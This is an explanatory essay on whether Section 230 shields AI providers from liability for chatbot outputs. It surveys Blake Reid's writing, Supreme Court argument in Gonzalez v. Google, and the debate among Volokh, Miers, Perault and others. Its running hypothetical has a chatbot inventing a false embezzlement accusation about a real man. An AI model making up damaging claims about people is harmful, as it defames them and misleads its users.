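# Blake E. Reid on whether Section 230 covers generative AI outputs

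## How Section 230 works and how AI reached the Supreme Court

Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Act in 1996. It shields websites and other online services from many lawsuits over what other people post on them. Lawyers disagree about whether it also shields a company whose chatbot generates the harmful text.

Suppose someone types a man's name into a chatbot and asks what he is known for. The chatbot answers that he embezzled money from a charity. The accusation is false and appears on no web page; the system made it up. He sues the AI provider (the company that develops or offers the system) for defamation over the output, meaning the text or image the system produces in answer to a prompt. If Section 230 covers that output, he loses, however careless the company was. If it doesn't, he still has to prove defamation, and the company can still raise other defenses, including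 the First Amendment. That defense may well be weaker than Section 230. Brannon and Holmes (2021), in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, thought the First Amendment likely protects services that host other people's speech less than the statute does.

Blake E. Reid has written about both Section 230 and AI. According to his faculty page, he is an associate professor at the University of Colorado's law school, where he works on telecommunications, Internet, copyright and disability law, and his first degree was in computer science. He publishes shorter pieces on his blog.

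In *Section 230 of What* (September 2020), Reid criticized the common habit of citing "Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act." The provision is part of the Communications Act of 1934. Congress added it through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, one part of which was titled the Communications Decency Act and has only nine sections. Judges still use "the CDA" to refer to Section 230.

### What a defendant has to show

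Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York court decision, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy ran an online message board and deleted some posts it found distasteful. The court reasoned that this made Prodigy a publisher, and so liable for the defamatory posts it had left up. Under that reasoning, a company that deleted nothing would have run less risk. The Tenth Circuit recounted this history in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (2009) and added that Congress had done more than overrule one case.

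Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." The Tenth Circuit read that sentence as setting three requirements, all of which a defendant must meet to receive immunity.

The first requirement is that the defendant provide an interactive computer service, defined as "any information service, system, or access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. The definition is broad, and an AI provider whose chatbot runs on servers open to the public should meet it.

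For (c)(1) to apply, the claim must also treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim does so almost by definition, since the wrong consists in communicating the statement to others. But if a job applicant sues a website for racial discrimination in hiring, the claim concerns the website's conduct as an employer, so (c)(1) does not protect it.

The remaining issue is the source of the information, which gives the man whom the chatbot called an embezzler his best argument. The immunity covers third-party content, which someone other than the defendant provided, but not first-party content, which the defendant created or developed at least in part. The distinction depends on subsection (f)(3) of the U.S. Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), which defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation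 or development" of information offered over the Internet or a similar service. Because partial responsibility is enough, a company can lose the immunity even if it shares responsibility with a user. "Development" also includes the work of people who helped shape the words without typing them, though Congress left judges to decide how far the term extends.

### The material contribution test

A broad reading of "development" could eliminate the immunity, since every website formats, sorts and displays what its users submit. Courts address this with the material contribution test. Under that test, a service becomes a content provider when it helps create what makes the content unlawful, and displaying the content is not enough.

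The test comes from a case against Roommates.com, a site with about 150,000 listings that matched people looking for rooms with people who had them. The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2007), a three-judge panel opinion that a larger panel later replaced, describes how the site worked. To register, users had to choose answers from menus, giving their sex and whether children would live in the household. Those with a room to rent also disclosed the sexual orientation of the people already there. Users could then write in an empty box labeled "Additional Comments," where some said they preferred white men. Two fair housing groups sued under the Fair Housing Act, which generally prohibits housing advertisements that express such preferences.

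Eleven judges reheard the case and ruled in April 2008. The vote was 8 to 3, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, and the outcome matched the earlier panel's. Davis Wright Tremaine (2008), a law firm, warned website owners about the new rule: a site that "materially contributes" to the alleged illegality may forfeit its immunity, whereas one that offers "neutral" tools for communicating keeps it. The menus were what sank Roommates.com. ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit* put the weight on compulsion, because the site required users to supply information that nobody could lawfully demand of them in person or by telephone. For the empty box the site stayed immune. It had asked for nothing in particular there, and the users who discriminated did so on their own initiative. (The judges were deciding only on immunity. Whether the site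 had actually broken the housing law was a separate question.)

A year later the Tenth Circuit applied the same idea to a company that had written none of the material at issue. From February 2003 to January 2006, Accusearch's website, Abika.com, advertised the details of calls to or from any telephone number. A customer paid a fee and chose a type of search. Accusearch forwarded the order to an outside researcher and emailed the results to the customer, who never dealt with the researcher. With a few exceptions, federal law forbids telephone companies to disclose such records without consent, so obtaining them almost inevitably required breaking that law, fraud or theft.

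When the Federal Trade Commission sued, Accusearch replied that telephone companies and researchers had provided the information. The Tenth Circuit held that Accusearch was itself an information content provider, and upheld a judgment that included giving up $199,692.71 in profits. Under the court's standard, a service is responsible for developing offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content," as quoted in the Student Press Law Center's *Web site operator liable for encouraging third-party publication of illicit content* (2009). Accusearch had solicited orders for confidential records knowing that its researchers obtained them by fraud or other illegal means.

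In a concurring opinion quoted in Goldman's *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, a judge called the majority's reading "an unnecessary extension" of the words "responsible" and "development." Goldman worried that such loose language could narrow the immunity considerably, though he also considered Accusearch, as a retailer of illicit goods, already at the edge of the statute's coverage. That is one reason for some caution in applying the case to chatbots. Another is that in both cases someone outside the company supplied the raw material, either a user's stated preference or a stranger's phone records, and the judges had to decide what the company had added, so neither court had to deal with software that wrote the offending sentence itself.

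### "Pick, choose, analyze, or digest"

The definition of "access software provider" has also become important to AI, though indirectly. An access software provider is one of the three kinds of interactive computer service, and (f)(4) defines it by what its software or tools do. They may "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content," "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," or perform any of a longer list of functions that includes transmitting, caching, organizing, and translating content.

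These verbs help to identify who can claim the immunity. Defenders of online services also read the list as a guide to what a service can safely do, because it would be odd if a company qualified for protection by picking and organizing content and then lost it for doing so. On that reading, a chatbot's protection depends heavily on how broadly the verbs are interpreted. Condensing a newspaper article looks a lot like digesting content, but making up a claim that someone embezzled money is much harder to fit under any of the verbs. None of them means "write," and the nearest equivalents, "creation" and "development," appear in (f)(3), where they describe activities that cause a company to lose its immunity.

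### *Gonzalez v. Google*

The Supreme Court first took up the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), a case about videos. According to the Court's opinion, terrorists from the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 130 people in Paris in 2015, including Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, for aiding and abetting ISIS. The trial court dismissed the complaint, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed, holding that Section 230 barred most of the claims.

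By the time the justices heard the case on February 21, 2023, the family's complaint had narrowed to YouTube's recommendation of ISIS videos. Their lawyer, Eric Schnapper, agreed under questioning from Justice Sonia Sotomayor that they no longer faulted YouTube for leaving the videos on its site. In *Transcript*, the full text republished by Hendrix (2023), Schnapper makes two main arguments from the statute's wording. He says YouTube partly created its preview images, or thumbnails, because it supplied the web address embedded in each one. He also says YouTube was no longer acting as an interactive computer service when it lined up further videos that nobody had requested.

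Lisa Blatt, for Google, answered that all publishing requires organization, so if organizing counted as a separate act, plaintiffs could always get around (c)(1). Malcolm Stewart, for the federal government, took a middle position. He argued that YouTube had immunity for the videos but not for its choices about whom to show them to, although those choices would seldom break any law.

Several justices were uncomfortable. Justice Elena Kagan called Section 230 a "pre-algorithm statute" and wondered whether Congress, rather than the Court, should redraw it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned dividing (c)(1) into elements. "I don't see three elements in this," she told Schnapper. She saw a single sentence that Congress had directed against the strict publisher liability of *Stratton Oakmont*. Her reading would make the immunity much narrower than the one lower courts have recognized.

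Justice Neil Gorsuch raised AI while questioning Schnapper, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). He first asked Schnapper to accept two premises. The first was that a company that picks, chooses, analyzes or digests content is an access software provider, and so normally protected. The second was that it must do something more to become a content provider under (f)(3). Schnapper had already rejected the first premise. He later told Justice Brett Kavanaugh that he thought the (f)(4) list concerned companies such as CompuServe, which in 1996 gave customers software on diskettes, and that YouTube was a different kind of service.

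Gorsuch then turned to the Ninth Circuit's "neutral tools" rule, under which a company keeps its immunity if its software treats all content alike. He restated what he took to be Schnapper's objection, that artificial intelligence can generate content even under neutral rules. "Artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he said. That would be content beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting, "and that is not protected," he said, before adding, "let's assume that's right, okay?"

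Gorsuch's famous remark was partly a paraphrase of counsel's argument and partly a premise for his question about YouTube. He asked whether a recommendation was content that YouTube generated or was more like picking and choosing, or whether the Court should send the case back so that the Ninth Circuit could reconsider it without its neutral tools rule. Schnapper replied, to laughter, that this was not the family's theory but that he would take it over Blatt's. When Gorsuch pressed him on whether the analysis was correct, Schnapper said yes. He suggested that software could produce a catalogue of ISIS videos and that the catalogue would be a new work, much as a compilation is in copyright law.

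Gorsuch used AI as an example again when he summarized the government's position to Stewart, who disagreed with part of the summary. Stewart said that performing the (f)(4) functions leaves a company eligible for immunity, but that the immunity still covers only third-party content. A job site that steered better-paid openings to white applicants could not defend itself by saying that it had merely sorted other people's listings. Gorsuch spoke more for himself with Blatt, who had just conceded that, in the abstract, an interactive computer service could be liable for some residual content. He said it seemed to him that companies can use "algorithms as well as persons to generate content." The exchanges suggest that Gorsuch thinks software can generate content in the sense of the statute and that he leans toward leaving such content unprotected, although he stated only the first point as his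 opinion and assumed the second.

Justice Clarence Thomas was the only other member of the Court to mention AI. He asked Stewart to respond to "Justice Gorsuch's hypothetical," but Stewart talked about software that decides which video reaches which viewer, and nobody discussed the poetry example. VentureBeat's *Could Big Tech be liable for generative AI output* described Gorsuch's remarks as a hypothetical, while the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presented them as a settled opinion about ChatGPT, which he had not named. Reid's later blog post, *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap*, criticized Thomas and Gorsuch for their reading of the statute on a different point.

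The Court decided none of these questions. During the argument, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether the family's case could survive if the plaintiffs lost in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case with nearly identical allegations. They lost unanimously on May 18, 2023, in an opinion by Thomas that found the allegations insufficient. The same day, the Court issued a short unsigned opinion in *Gonzalez*, which the Free Speech Center quotes. The justices chose to "decline to address the application of Section 230" because the complaint seemed to state little if any plausible claim.

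The Court also vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back, as Proskauer's *Antitrust and Section 230* reported. Cease and Farhi (2023), in *A No-Decision Decision*, concluded that the protection lower courts had given recommendations remained in place. That protection rested on little precedent, since Schnapper had counted only three appellate decisions on the point, including the one the Court had just vacated. In 2026, appeals court judges were still disputing whether Section 230 covers recommendations, according to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*.

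## What Reid has written about Section 230 and AI

Reid does not appear to have published a view on whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. His blog posts and articles on the statute concern platforms that carry other people's speech. (This excludes the communications law casebook by Kang, Butler and Reid, which is in its eighth edition.) Applying his reasoning to chatbots therefore means extending it, and he may not agree with the result.

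Reid came closest to the subject in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In posts on Bluesky, he compared the moratorium's wording with the word "publisher" in Section 230. Subsection (c)(1) depends on that word, but the statute does not define it, and lawyers have disputed its meaning for decades. They still disagree, for instance, about whether it includes distributors such as bookshops, which were traditionally liable for a defamatory book only if they knew or should have known what was in it. The comparison seems to be a warning about drafting and implies nothing about whether an AI provider publishes its chatbot's answers.

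Congress left the moratorium out of the final bill. On a podcast from FIRE, a free speech organization, Corbin Barthold said that the provision was not well crafted and that ten years was "kind of insane." The host, Nico Perrino, pointed out that Section 230 has no expiry date. The idea returned in a different form in an executive order that the White House issued on December 11, 2025. The order told federal agencies to challenge conflicting state AI laws and urged a national framework to override them (LexBlog, 2026). The drafting problem remains because that framework would still have to be written.

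### What losing the immunity would mean

*So You Want to Reform Section 230*, a blog post from January 2021, explains what Reid thinks the statute does. Politicians in both parties wanted to change it, and Reid complained that few could name the problem they hoped to solve. Substantively, he wrote, the statute lets platforms do more or less as they like in "filtering, carrying, presenting, ordering" what users post, with exceptions for things like copyright infringement and federal crimes. Procedurally, it lets them get rid of lawsuits over those decisions early and cheaply, including suits that would have failed anyway.

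Removing Section 230's immunity does not itself make anything illegal; some other law has to do that. Almost all of the statute's existing exemptions, Reid noted, leave room for an established body of law, such as copyright, that already imposes specific duties on platforms. Reid, who called outright repeal "a terrible idea," argued that where no such law exists, removing the immunity mostly invites weak lawsuits, which the largest companies can afford to fight but their would-be competitors often can't.

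But Reid wanted people to be more open to exceptions to the immunity for specific, well-justified laws that the First Amendment allows. One of his examples was disability law, where Harvard had used Section 230, with partial success, against a suit by the National Association of the Deaf over uncaptioned videos. Another was product liability, which a colleague had suggested applying to online retailers such as Amazon when they sell broken products that hurt people. He also thought that anyone who opposes allowing lawsuits should at least consider a more modest remedy for victims, perhaps a system in which platforms take material down after a complaint.

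If the same reasoning applies to AI, a ruling that Section 230 does not cover chatbots would only let a plaintiff's case begin. A family that blames a chatbot for a death, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, would still need a claim such as negligence or product liability. The AI provider's only certain loss would be the chance to have the case dismissed early and inexpensively.

Platforms may also be losing the ability to get lawsuits dismissed early. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not immunity from suit. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt objected that early dismissal had been the statute's real benefit. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, the procedural half of Reid's 2021 description will be outdated, and AI providers will have less to gain from Section 230 even if it covers them.

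### Two kinds of speech

Reid's post on *Doe v. Snap* is more useful for the chatbot question because he explains whose speech the statute protects. In July 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, a suit against the company behind Snapchat. Thomas dissented, joined by Gorsuch. Part of their objection stemmed from the oral argument in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a pair of challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate users' posts. The Court had decided those challenges on July 1, sending both back to the lower courts because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), neither appeals court had analyzed everything the laws applied to.

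At that argument, Gorsuch asked Paul Clement, the lawyer for the platforms' trade association, how moderation could be the platforms' own speech under the First Amendment but not under Section 230. Clement said that was his position, as a matter of statutory interpretation. Reid thought Clement had botched the answer because it seemed to accept Gorsuch's assumption that both laws concern the same speech.

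Reid answers by separating the platform's speech from its users' speech. A platform's choice to delete one post and keep another is its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The posts are still the users' speech, and Section 230 bars liability that depends on treating the platform as the speaker of those posts. So a platform can challenge a Texas law about what it must carry and deny liability for a user's libel without contradicting itself.

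He then considered two arguments that might still support Gorsuch's complaint. The first is that Section 230 is a bargain in which platforms opt for immunity and give up their status as speakers under the First Amendment. Reid replied that nobody opts in, because the statute applies to every provider automatically. The second is that Section 230 narrows the range of speakers the First Amendment protects. The Fifth Circuit, in upholding the Texas law, had conceded that Congress cannot amend the Constitution by ordinary legislation, but it still read Section 230 as reflecting Congress's judgment that platforms are not speakers. Reid sided with Judge Leslie Southwick, who had dissented in part and thought that Congress had made no such judgment and that it would not matter if it had.

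Reid prefers to read Section 230 as going further than the First Amendment by giving platforms blanket immunity for their users' speech. He credited this reading to Southwick and Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes often about the statute. Goldman (2019) argued that Section 230 gives defendants more substantive and procedural protection than the First Amendment does, and that the First Amendment would not make up the difference if Congress cut the statute back.

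Reid had dealt with the bargain theory at greater length in *Uncommon Carriage* (2024), an article on common carriers, which are businesses, such as telephone companies, that generally have to serve everyone. Adam Candeub's *Bargaining for Free Speech* (2020) places Section 230 in a long tradition of "regulatory bargains," in which a government offers benefits such as relief from liability. Broadcasters, for example, got licenses and accepted rules about what they aired. Reid replied that platforms have had Section 230 for more than twenty-five years without needing a license or owing anything in return. Candeub himself had written that the government requires "nothing" of them. Reid added that broadcasters and cable companies kept their First Amendment rights after accepting such bargains. They have regularly gone to court over their obligations, and judges have rarely, if ever, rejected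 their arguments just by finding a waiver.

Eugene Volokh, another law professor, has a version of the bargain that avoids some of these objections. In *Common Carrier Status as Quid Pro Quo for § 230(c)(1) Immunity*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he proposes that Congress could offer platforms immunity if they choose to act as common carriers, like phone companies. Reid's point that immunity is currently automatic doesn't answer a proposal to change the law. Reid makes a better argument in his 2021 post, where he wrote that if the First Amendment forbids Congress to order a platform to do something, making Section 230 conditional on it isn't necessarily any more constitutional.

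Reid accepted that there are plausible policy arguments for amending Section 230 to hold platforms more responsible for what they carry. "But the Court isn't Congress," he wrote, and he saw no plausible argument from the text or the history for the change that Thomas and Gorsuch wanted. In a footnote, he added that the statute has plenty of arguable ambiguities, including the scope of the publisher-or-speaker immunity. His position is therefore narrower than the tone of the post suggests, since he rejected one criticism of the immunity and left room for others.

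In later work, Reid (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the Supreme Court alone. In *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment*, he argues that the Court used to depend on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to develop detailed rules before judges reviewed them. He thinks the Court lacks the technical expertise to develop such rules itself. He wants it to return power to federal agencies and repair its working relationship with Congress and the lower courts.

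### *Anderson v. TikTok*

Eight weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear *Doe v. Snap*, the Third Circuit linked the two kinds of speech that Reid had treated as separate. Tawainna Anderson had sued TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and Nylah died after trying it.

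The majority in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* distinguished third-party speech from first-party speech. It relied on *Moody*, where the Supreme Court had described compiling and ordering other people's posts as a platform's own expressive activity. The majority reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression under the First Amendment, they are also first-party speech under Section 230, and the immunity does not apply. A footnote limited the ruling to videos that TikTok promotes without any specific request. If Nylah had found the video by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of third-party content.

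Reid wrote his post before this decision. He and the majority agree that a platform's selection of posts is its own speech, but it is hard to say whether Anderson was suing over the recommendation or the video. TikTok made the recommendation, but somebody else made the video, and the recommendation was harmful only because of what the video showed. On Reid's account, a judge would have to ask whether the claim treats TikTok as the speaker of the video. He does not explain in the *Doe v. Snap* post how to answer that in a case about recommendations. In his 2021 post, however, he lists "presenting" and "ordering" users' posts among the decisions that Section 230 leaves to platforms, which suggests that he would think the Third Circuit was wrong.

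Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, objected that every service curates what its users post, if only by enforcing its terms of service, so the majority's standard in *Anderson v. TikTok* would leave no service with any immunity. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* similarly argued that the decision to host someone's post is also protected expression, so by the court's logic it too would be first-party speech. This objection is hard to meet because Section 230 was supposed to protect hosting. The footnote about searching helps only a little. It separates promoting a video from storing one, but if the test is whether the First Amendment protects the platform's choice, both would count as first-party speech.

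The ruling also had defenders. TeachPrivacy (2024), a privacy law blog, welcomed it as a long overdue limit on courts that had stretched the immunity far beyond what Congress intended. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, approved of the result but not the court's reasoning. EPIC thinks that Section 230 does not bar claims about the harm done by TikTok's own algorithmic design, and that the court should have reached its result by reading the statute carefully. That approach fits better with Reid's separation because it does not make the statute's coverage depend on what counts as speech under the Constitution.

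The majority's approach creates a trade-off between the two protections. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* calls them "inversely related": the more a feed expresses the platform's own views, the less Section 230 protects it. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell, describes the same trade-off and adds that algorithms make the line harder to draw. In Reid's account, by contrast, a platform can have both protections in the same case because they apply to different people's speech.

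Not all courts have followed the Third Circuit. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit treated Facebook's sorting of posts as part of publishing them, and held that Section 230 barred a suit by the child of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. State governments have also challenged the design of the apps. In October 2024, according to Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, Illinois joined thirteen other states in enforcement actions against TikTok, alleging that the company had designed features that harm young users.

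Courts may also come to doubt that a personalized feed is the platform's own speech. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, reports that Judge Edward Davila denied Google, Meta and TikTok a preliminary injunction in their free-speech challenges, letting California enforce part of a law that generally bars personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. A judge can uphold such a law and still regard feeds as speech. But if feeds are not the platforms' speech, the Third Circuit's argument fails, though EPIC's argument about design survives. In *Moody*, Barrett raised a related doubt when she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a company leaves a large language model to decide which posts are hateful.

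### Counting the speakers in a chatbot's answer

Reid has not applied his distinction to chatbots, so applying it here is an inference from his work. The platform cases he writes about always involve at least two speakers, a user who wrote the post and a platform that decided what to do with it. Section 230 protects the platform because the words came from the user. When the chatbot accuses a man of embezzlement, the user has typed only a name and a question, and the accusation first appears in the output. If it appears nowhere else, the AI provider has trouble identifying "another information content provider" who supplied it, and Reid's reason for immunity does not apply.

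Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* makes a similar argument without relying on Reid. It argues that if AI companies claim a chatbot only remixes information from its training data, that defense should fail when a plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. This may be difficult to prove for training data the size of a large part of the web, though a made-up crime attributed to a private person is probably one of the easier cases.

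An AI provider could argue that the chatbot itself is a second speaker. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) raises the possibility that a chatbot might count as a separate information content provider, since its developer cannot predict every response. But the victim of a libel on a social network can at least sue the user who wrote it, while nobody can sue a chatbot. Volokh, whom Reason quotes, warned that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." Reid's 2021 remark about finding some remedy for victims suggests a similar concern, although he was writing about users' posts.

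This inference does not depend on *Anderson*. The Third Circuit had to explain how a stranger's video could give rise to a claim about TikTok's own speech, and critics of the decision say its explanation would destroy the immunity for everyone. A plaintiff defamed by a chatbot needs no such explanation if the AI provider's system composed the sentence. Someone can therefore agree with Goldman that *Anderson* was badly wrong and still conclude that Section 230 does not cover the output. The Third Circuit's exception for searches would not obviously help the AI provider either. Although a chatbot does respond to a specific request, the court treated searches differently because TikTok would then be supplying something a third party had made.

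A court could deny immunity for something a chatbot made up without contradicting Reid's advice that the justices leave any remaking of the statute to Congress. He was objecting to a change without support in the text, and the court could cite the text's requirement that the information come from another provider. Denying immunity would not settle whether the First Amendment protects the output or whose speech it is.

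The number of speakers is less clear when the user supplies more of the content. If the user writes a libelous accusation and asks the chatbot to correct the grammar, the output contains a libel that the user composed, and there are again two speakers, much as on a social network. If the user instead asks for a more damaging version and the chatbot adds a second crime, the user is responsible for the first accusation and the AI provider is at least partly responsible for the second.

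## Who creates a chatbot's answer: the competing legal arguments

Reid's way of separating speakers works only if a judge can tell who created the words. A chatbot's answer has at least three possible creators: the company that built the system, the user who typed the prompt, and the people who wrote the training data. Lawyers began arguing over which of them created the answer within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and one prominent defender of immunity has since changed her mind.

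### Responsible "in part"

The textual case against immunity relies on the words "in part" in the definition of an information content provider. Matt Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a language model does not "develop" text that it drafts at a user's request. He pointed out that Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and that most Google results only identify existing websites. He thought a court might still grant immunity if a company used the same model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them.

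The two members of Congress who wrote the statute take the same view of generated text. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox (2023) wrote that the law does not protect anyone who creates content "even in part" and that applications like ChatGPT, "by definition, create content." Wyden, still a senator, told a Cato Institute conference in February 2026 that the statute "should not protect AI companies over claims about the content they generate," according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it. But neither man is hostile to the immunity, and Cox was a director of NetChoice, the trade association that fought the Florida and Texas laws.

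*Sorry Sydney*, a post by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, tries to rebut the argument that other people share the authorship. It describes a model's output as new information because the system transforms its training text so thoroughly. At most, the post argues, the people who wrote that text, the company and perhaps the user are all co-creators, and a co-creator has no immunity.

The phrase "in part" cannot decide every chatbot case. A website that adds a neutral headline to a user's libelous post has created something "in part," but it keeps its immunity under the material contribution test because it hasn't created the libel. The phrase does, however, prevent an AI provider from winning just by showing that somebody else was involved.

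The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* argues instead that most providers of language models resemble interactive computer services, not information content providers. This treats the two categories as mutually exclusive, but a company can belong to both, as Roommates.com did. Perault made the same mistake but reached the opposite conclusion, predicting that ChatGPT would be treated as a content provider "rather than" an interactive computer service and so lose immunity.

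### Who would bear the cost

Eugene Volokh warns that immunity would leave a libeled person with nobody to sue. In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he starts with *Zeran v. AOL*, an influential early decision, which held that Congress did not want tort law to burden companies that act as intermediaries for other people's messages. He argues that a company is not an intermediary when its program composes a message that nobody had expressed before. He adds that a chatbot's accusation may do more harm than a person's blog post found through a search engine, because people will associate the accusation with the program's own reputation. If Alan defames Betty on his blog, people who find the post through Google know that Alan wrote it.

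Derek Bambauer, a law professor, and Mihai Surdeanu, a computer scientist, argue in *Authorbots* (2023) that the threat of damages is "virtually useless" as a deterrent because any chatbot that makes errors will eventually produce a false statement about somebody. But a company that cannot eliminate its chatbot's errors can still reduce them, and damages also compensate the victim.

A better reply to Volokh is that Section 230 already leaves many victims without a remedy, since the person who posted a libel may be anonymous, abroad or broke. Volokh admits this and says only that the traditional cases leave someone to sue "at least in theory." His point about recourse therefore supports his reading of the text but probably couldn't replace it. That point also matters less when a user is at fault. Bambauer and Surdeanu think users face more legal risk than people realize, because someone who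 prompts a chatbot into a libel and then passes it on may be liable.

Perault accepted that AI providers lack immunity but worried about the consequences. Section 230 lets a company offer one product nationwide. Without it, companies might have to adapt their chatbots to each state's law or withdraw them from some states. He expected companies to restrict what their models would discuss, and start-ups to suffer most because they can't afford the lawyers. He considered two amendments, one deleting "in part" from the definition and one exempting language models that answer a query, and found both too generous. He preferred a separate law giving language models a narrow immunity that would expire after two years, while researchers studied what the models produced, but he didn't expect Congress to pass it. Perault is now head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *A Guide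 to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from the firm's policy newsletter, similarly warns that heavy liability could limit AI development to the largest companies.

Public Knowledge replied to Perault that national restaurant chains can also afford food poisoning lawsuits more easily than small restaurants can, but nobody thinks small restaurants should therefore be allowed to poison people. The group was willing to reconsider if the benefits of language models became apparent and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. The benefits are much easier to show today than when the group's post described ChatGPT as mostly "a fun toy," but the claim about frivolous lawsuits still needs evidence. These are arguments about what the law should be, and a judge who found the statute clear would have to leave them to Congress.

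### The user's prompt

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the fullest early case for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, a March 2023 rebuttal to Perault. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that OpenAI does not encourage unlawful prompts. She compared ChatGPT to the empty "Additional Comments" box on Roommates.com, for which the site kept its immunity. When a reader asked in the comments about a model that reaches a conclusion found nowhere on the Internet, Miers replied that her best argument still applied, because the content creation "rests with the user that provides the query." She left open what would happen if an AI began acting without any human prompting.

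An obvious weakness of the comparison with the comment box is that Roommates.com users wrote the discriminatory sentences themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question wants the chatbot to write the answer. The Tenth Circuit held that Accusearch was a content provider even though it did nothing until a customer placed an order, just as a chatbot produces no output until a user enters a prompt.

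An AI provider could try to distinguish *Accusearch*, because that company solicited orders it could hardly fill without somebody breaking the law, while a chatbot can answer most questions about people lawfully. Bambauer and Surdeanu suggest that a court might therefore treat a chatbot as a neutral tool and hold only the user responsible for misusing it. They think this depends partly on whether the chatbot produces libel mainly when users steer it toward libel or does so fairly often after neutral questions, which somebody would have to measure. It also depends on whether judges see a chatbot as an ordinary website feature or as something new. Justice Gorsuch's questions in *Gonzalez* suggest that he doubts the neutral tools rule itself.

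### Training text and search results

Miers also argued that ChatGPT's output consists entirely of third-party information collected from the web, which would make it much like a search engine's. Courts have protected search engines even when they do more than list links. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit gave Google immunity for the text snippets it automatically generates with each result. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a federal court in New Jersey extended the immunity to suggested search terms that linked a man's name with the word "criminal," because the suggestions showed only that other websites and users had made the connection.

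Volokh distinguishes these cases because snippets quote web pages and some kinds of autocomplete essentially quote earlier users, whereas a model's output is derivative in a much weaker sense. He observes that everyone writes with words other people have used, and that a blogger who copied each word of a libel from a different web page would still be its author.

The James Madison Institute (2025), a conservative think tank in Florida, concedes that people remix words too but argues that the comparison fails at the scale of the Internet. It warns that the technology may not survive if AI companies are responsible as publishers for everything their models produce, and says that the "spirit" of Section 230 is to prevent that. Scale is a good reason to protect a website that cannot read everything strangers post, but a weaker reason to protect a company whose own system writes the text. The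 institute's appeal to the statute's spirit also suggests that the statute's wording supports its argument less.

Bambauer and Surdeanu make the technical version of the argument. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are short fragments of text, and each word may reflect a different mixture of sources. "People reason; GPTs regurgitate," they write. That description was contestable in 2023 and is plainly out of date now, as is their belief that few people take ChatGPT's answers seriously. The better a model becomes at working out things its sources do not contain, the harder it is to describe its output, for legal purposes, as information that somebody else provided.

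Miers has abandoned this position herself. In January 2026, Reason quoted her as saying that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" and that their providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, which puts them outside Section 230. She reasons that developers control these systems tightly, so the output expresses the developers' own editorial framing. *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (Medill on the Hill, 2026) reports that she made a similar point at the Cato conference, describing "a lot of human, intentional decisions" in how companies train chatbots to determine what content is appropriate.

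She fears that excluding AI from the statute altogether would also remove protection when AI systems rank and sort material, curate databases that others compiled, or edit text without changing its meaning. SiliconANGLE quotes her as calling these "classically protected activities." Instead, she wants a new immunity designed for generative AI and its mixed authorship, and she finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. Her position is fairly close to Perault's in the article she had set out to rebut.

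### How the system is built

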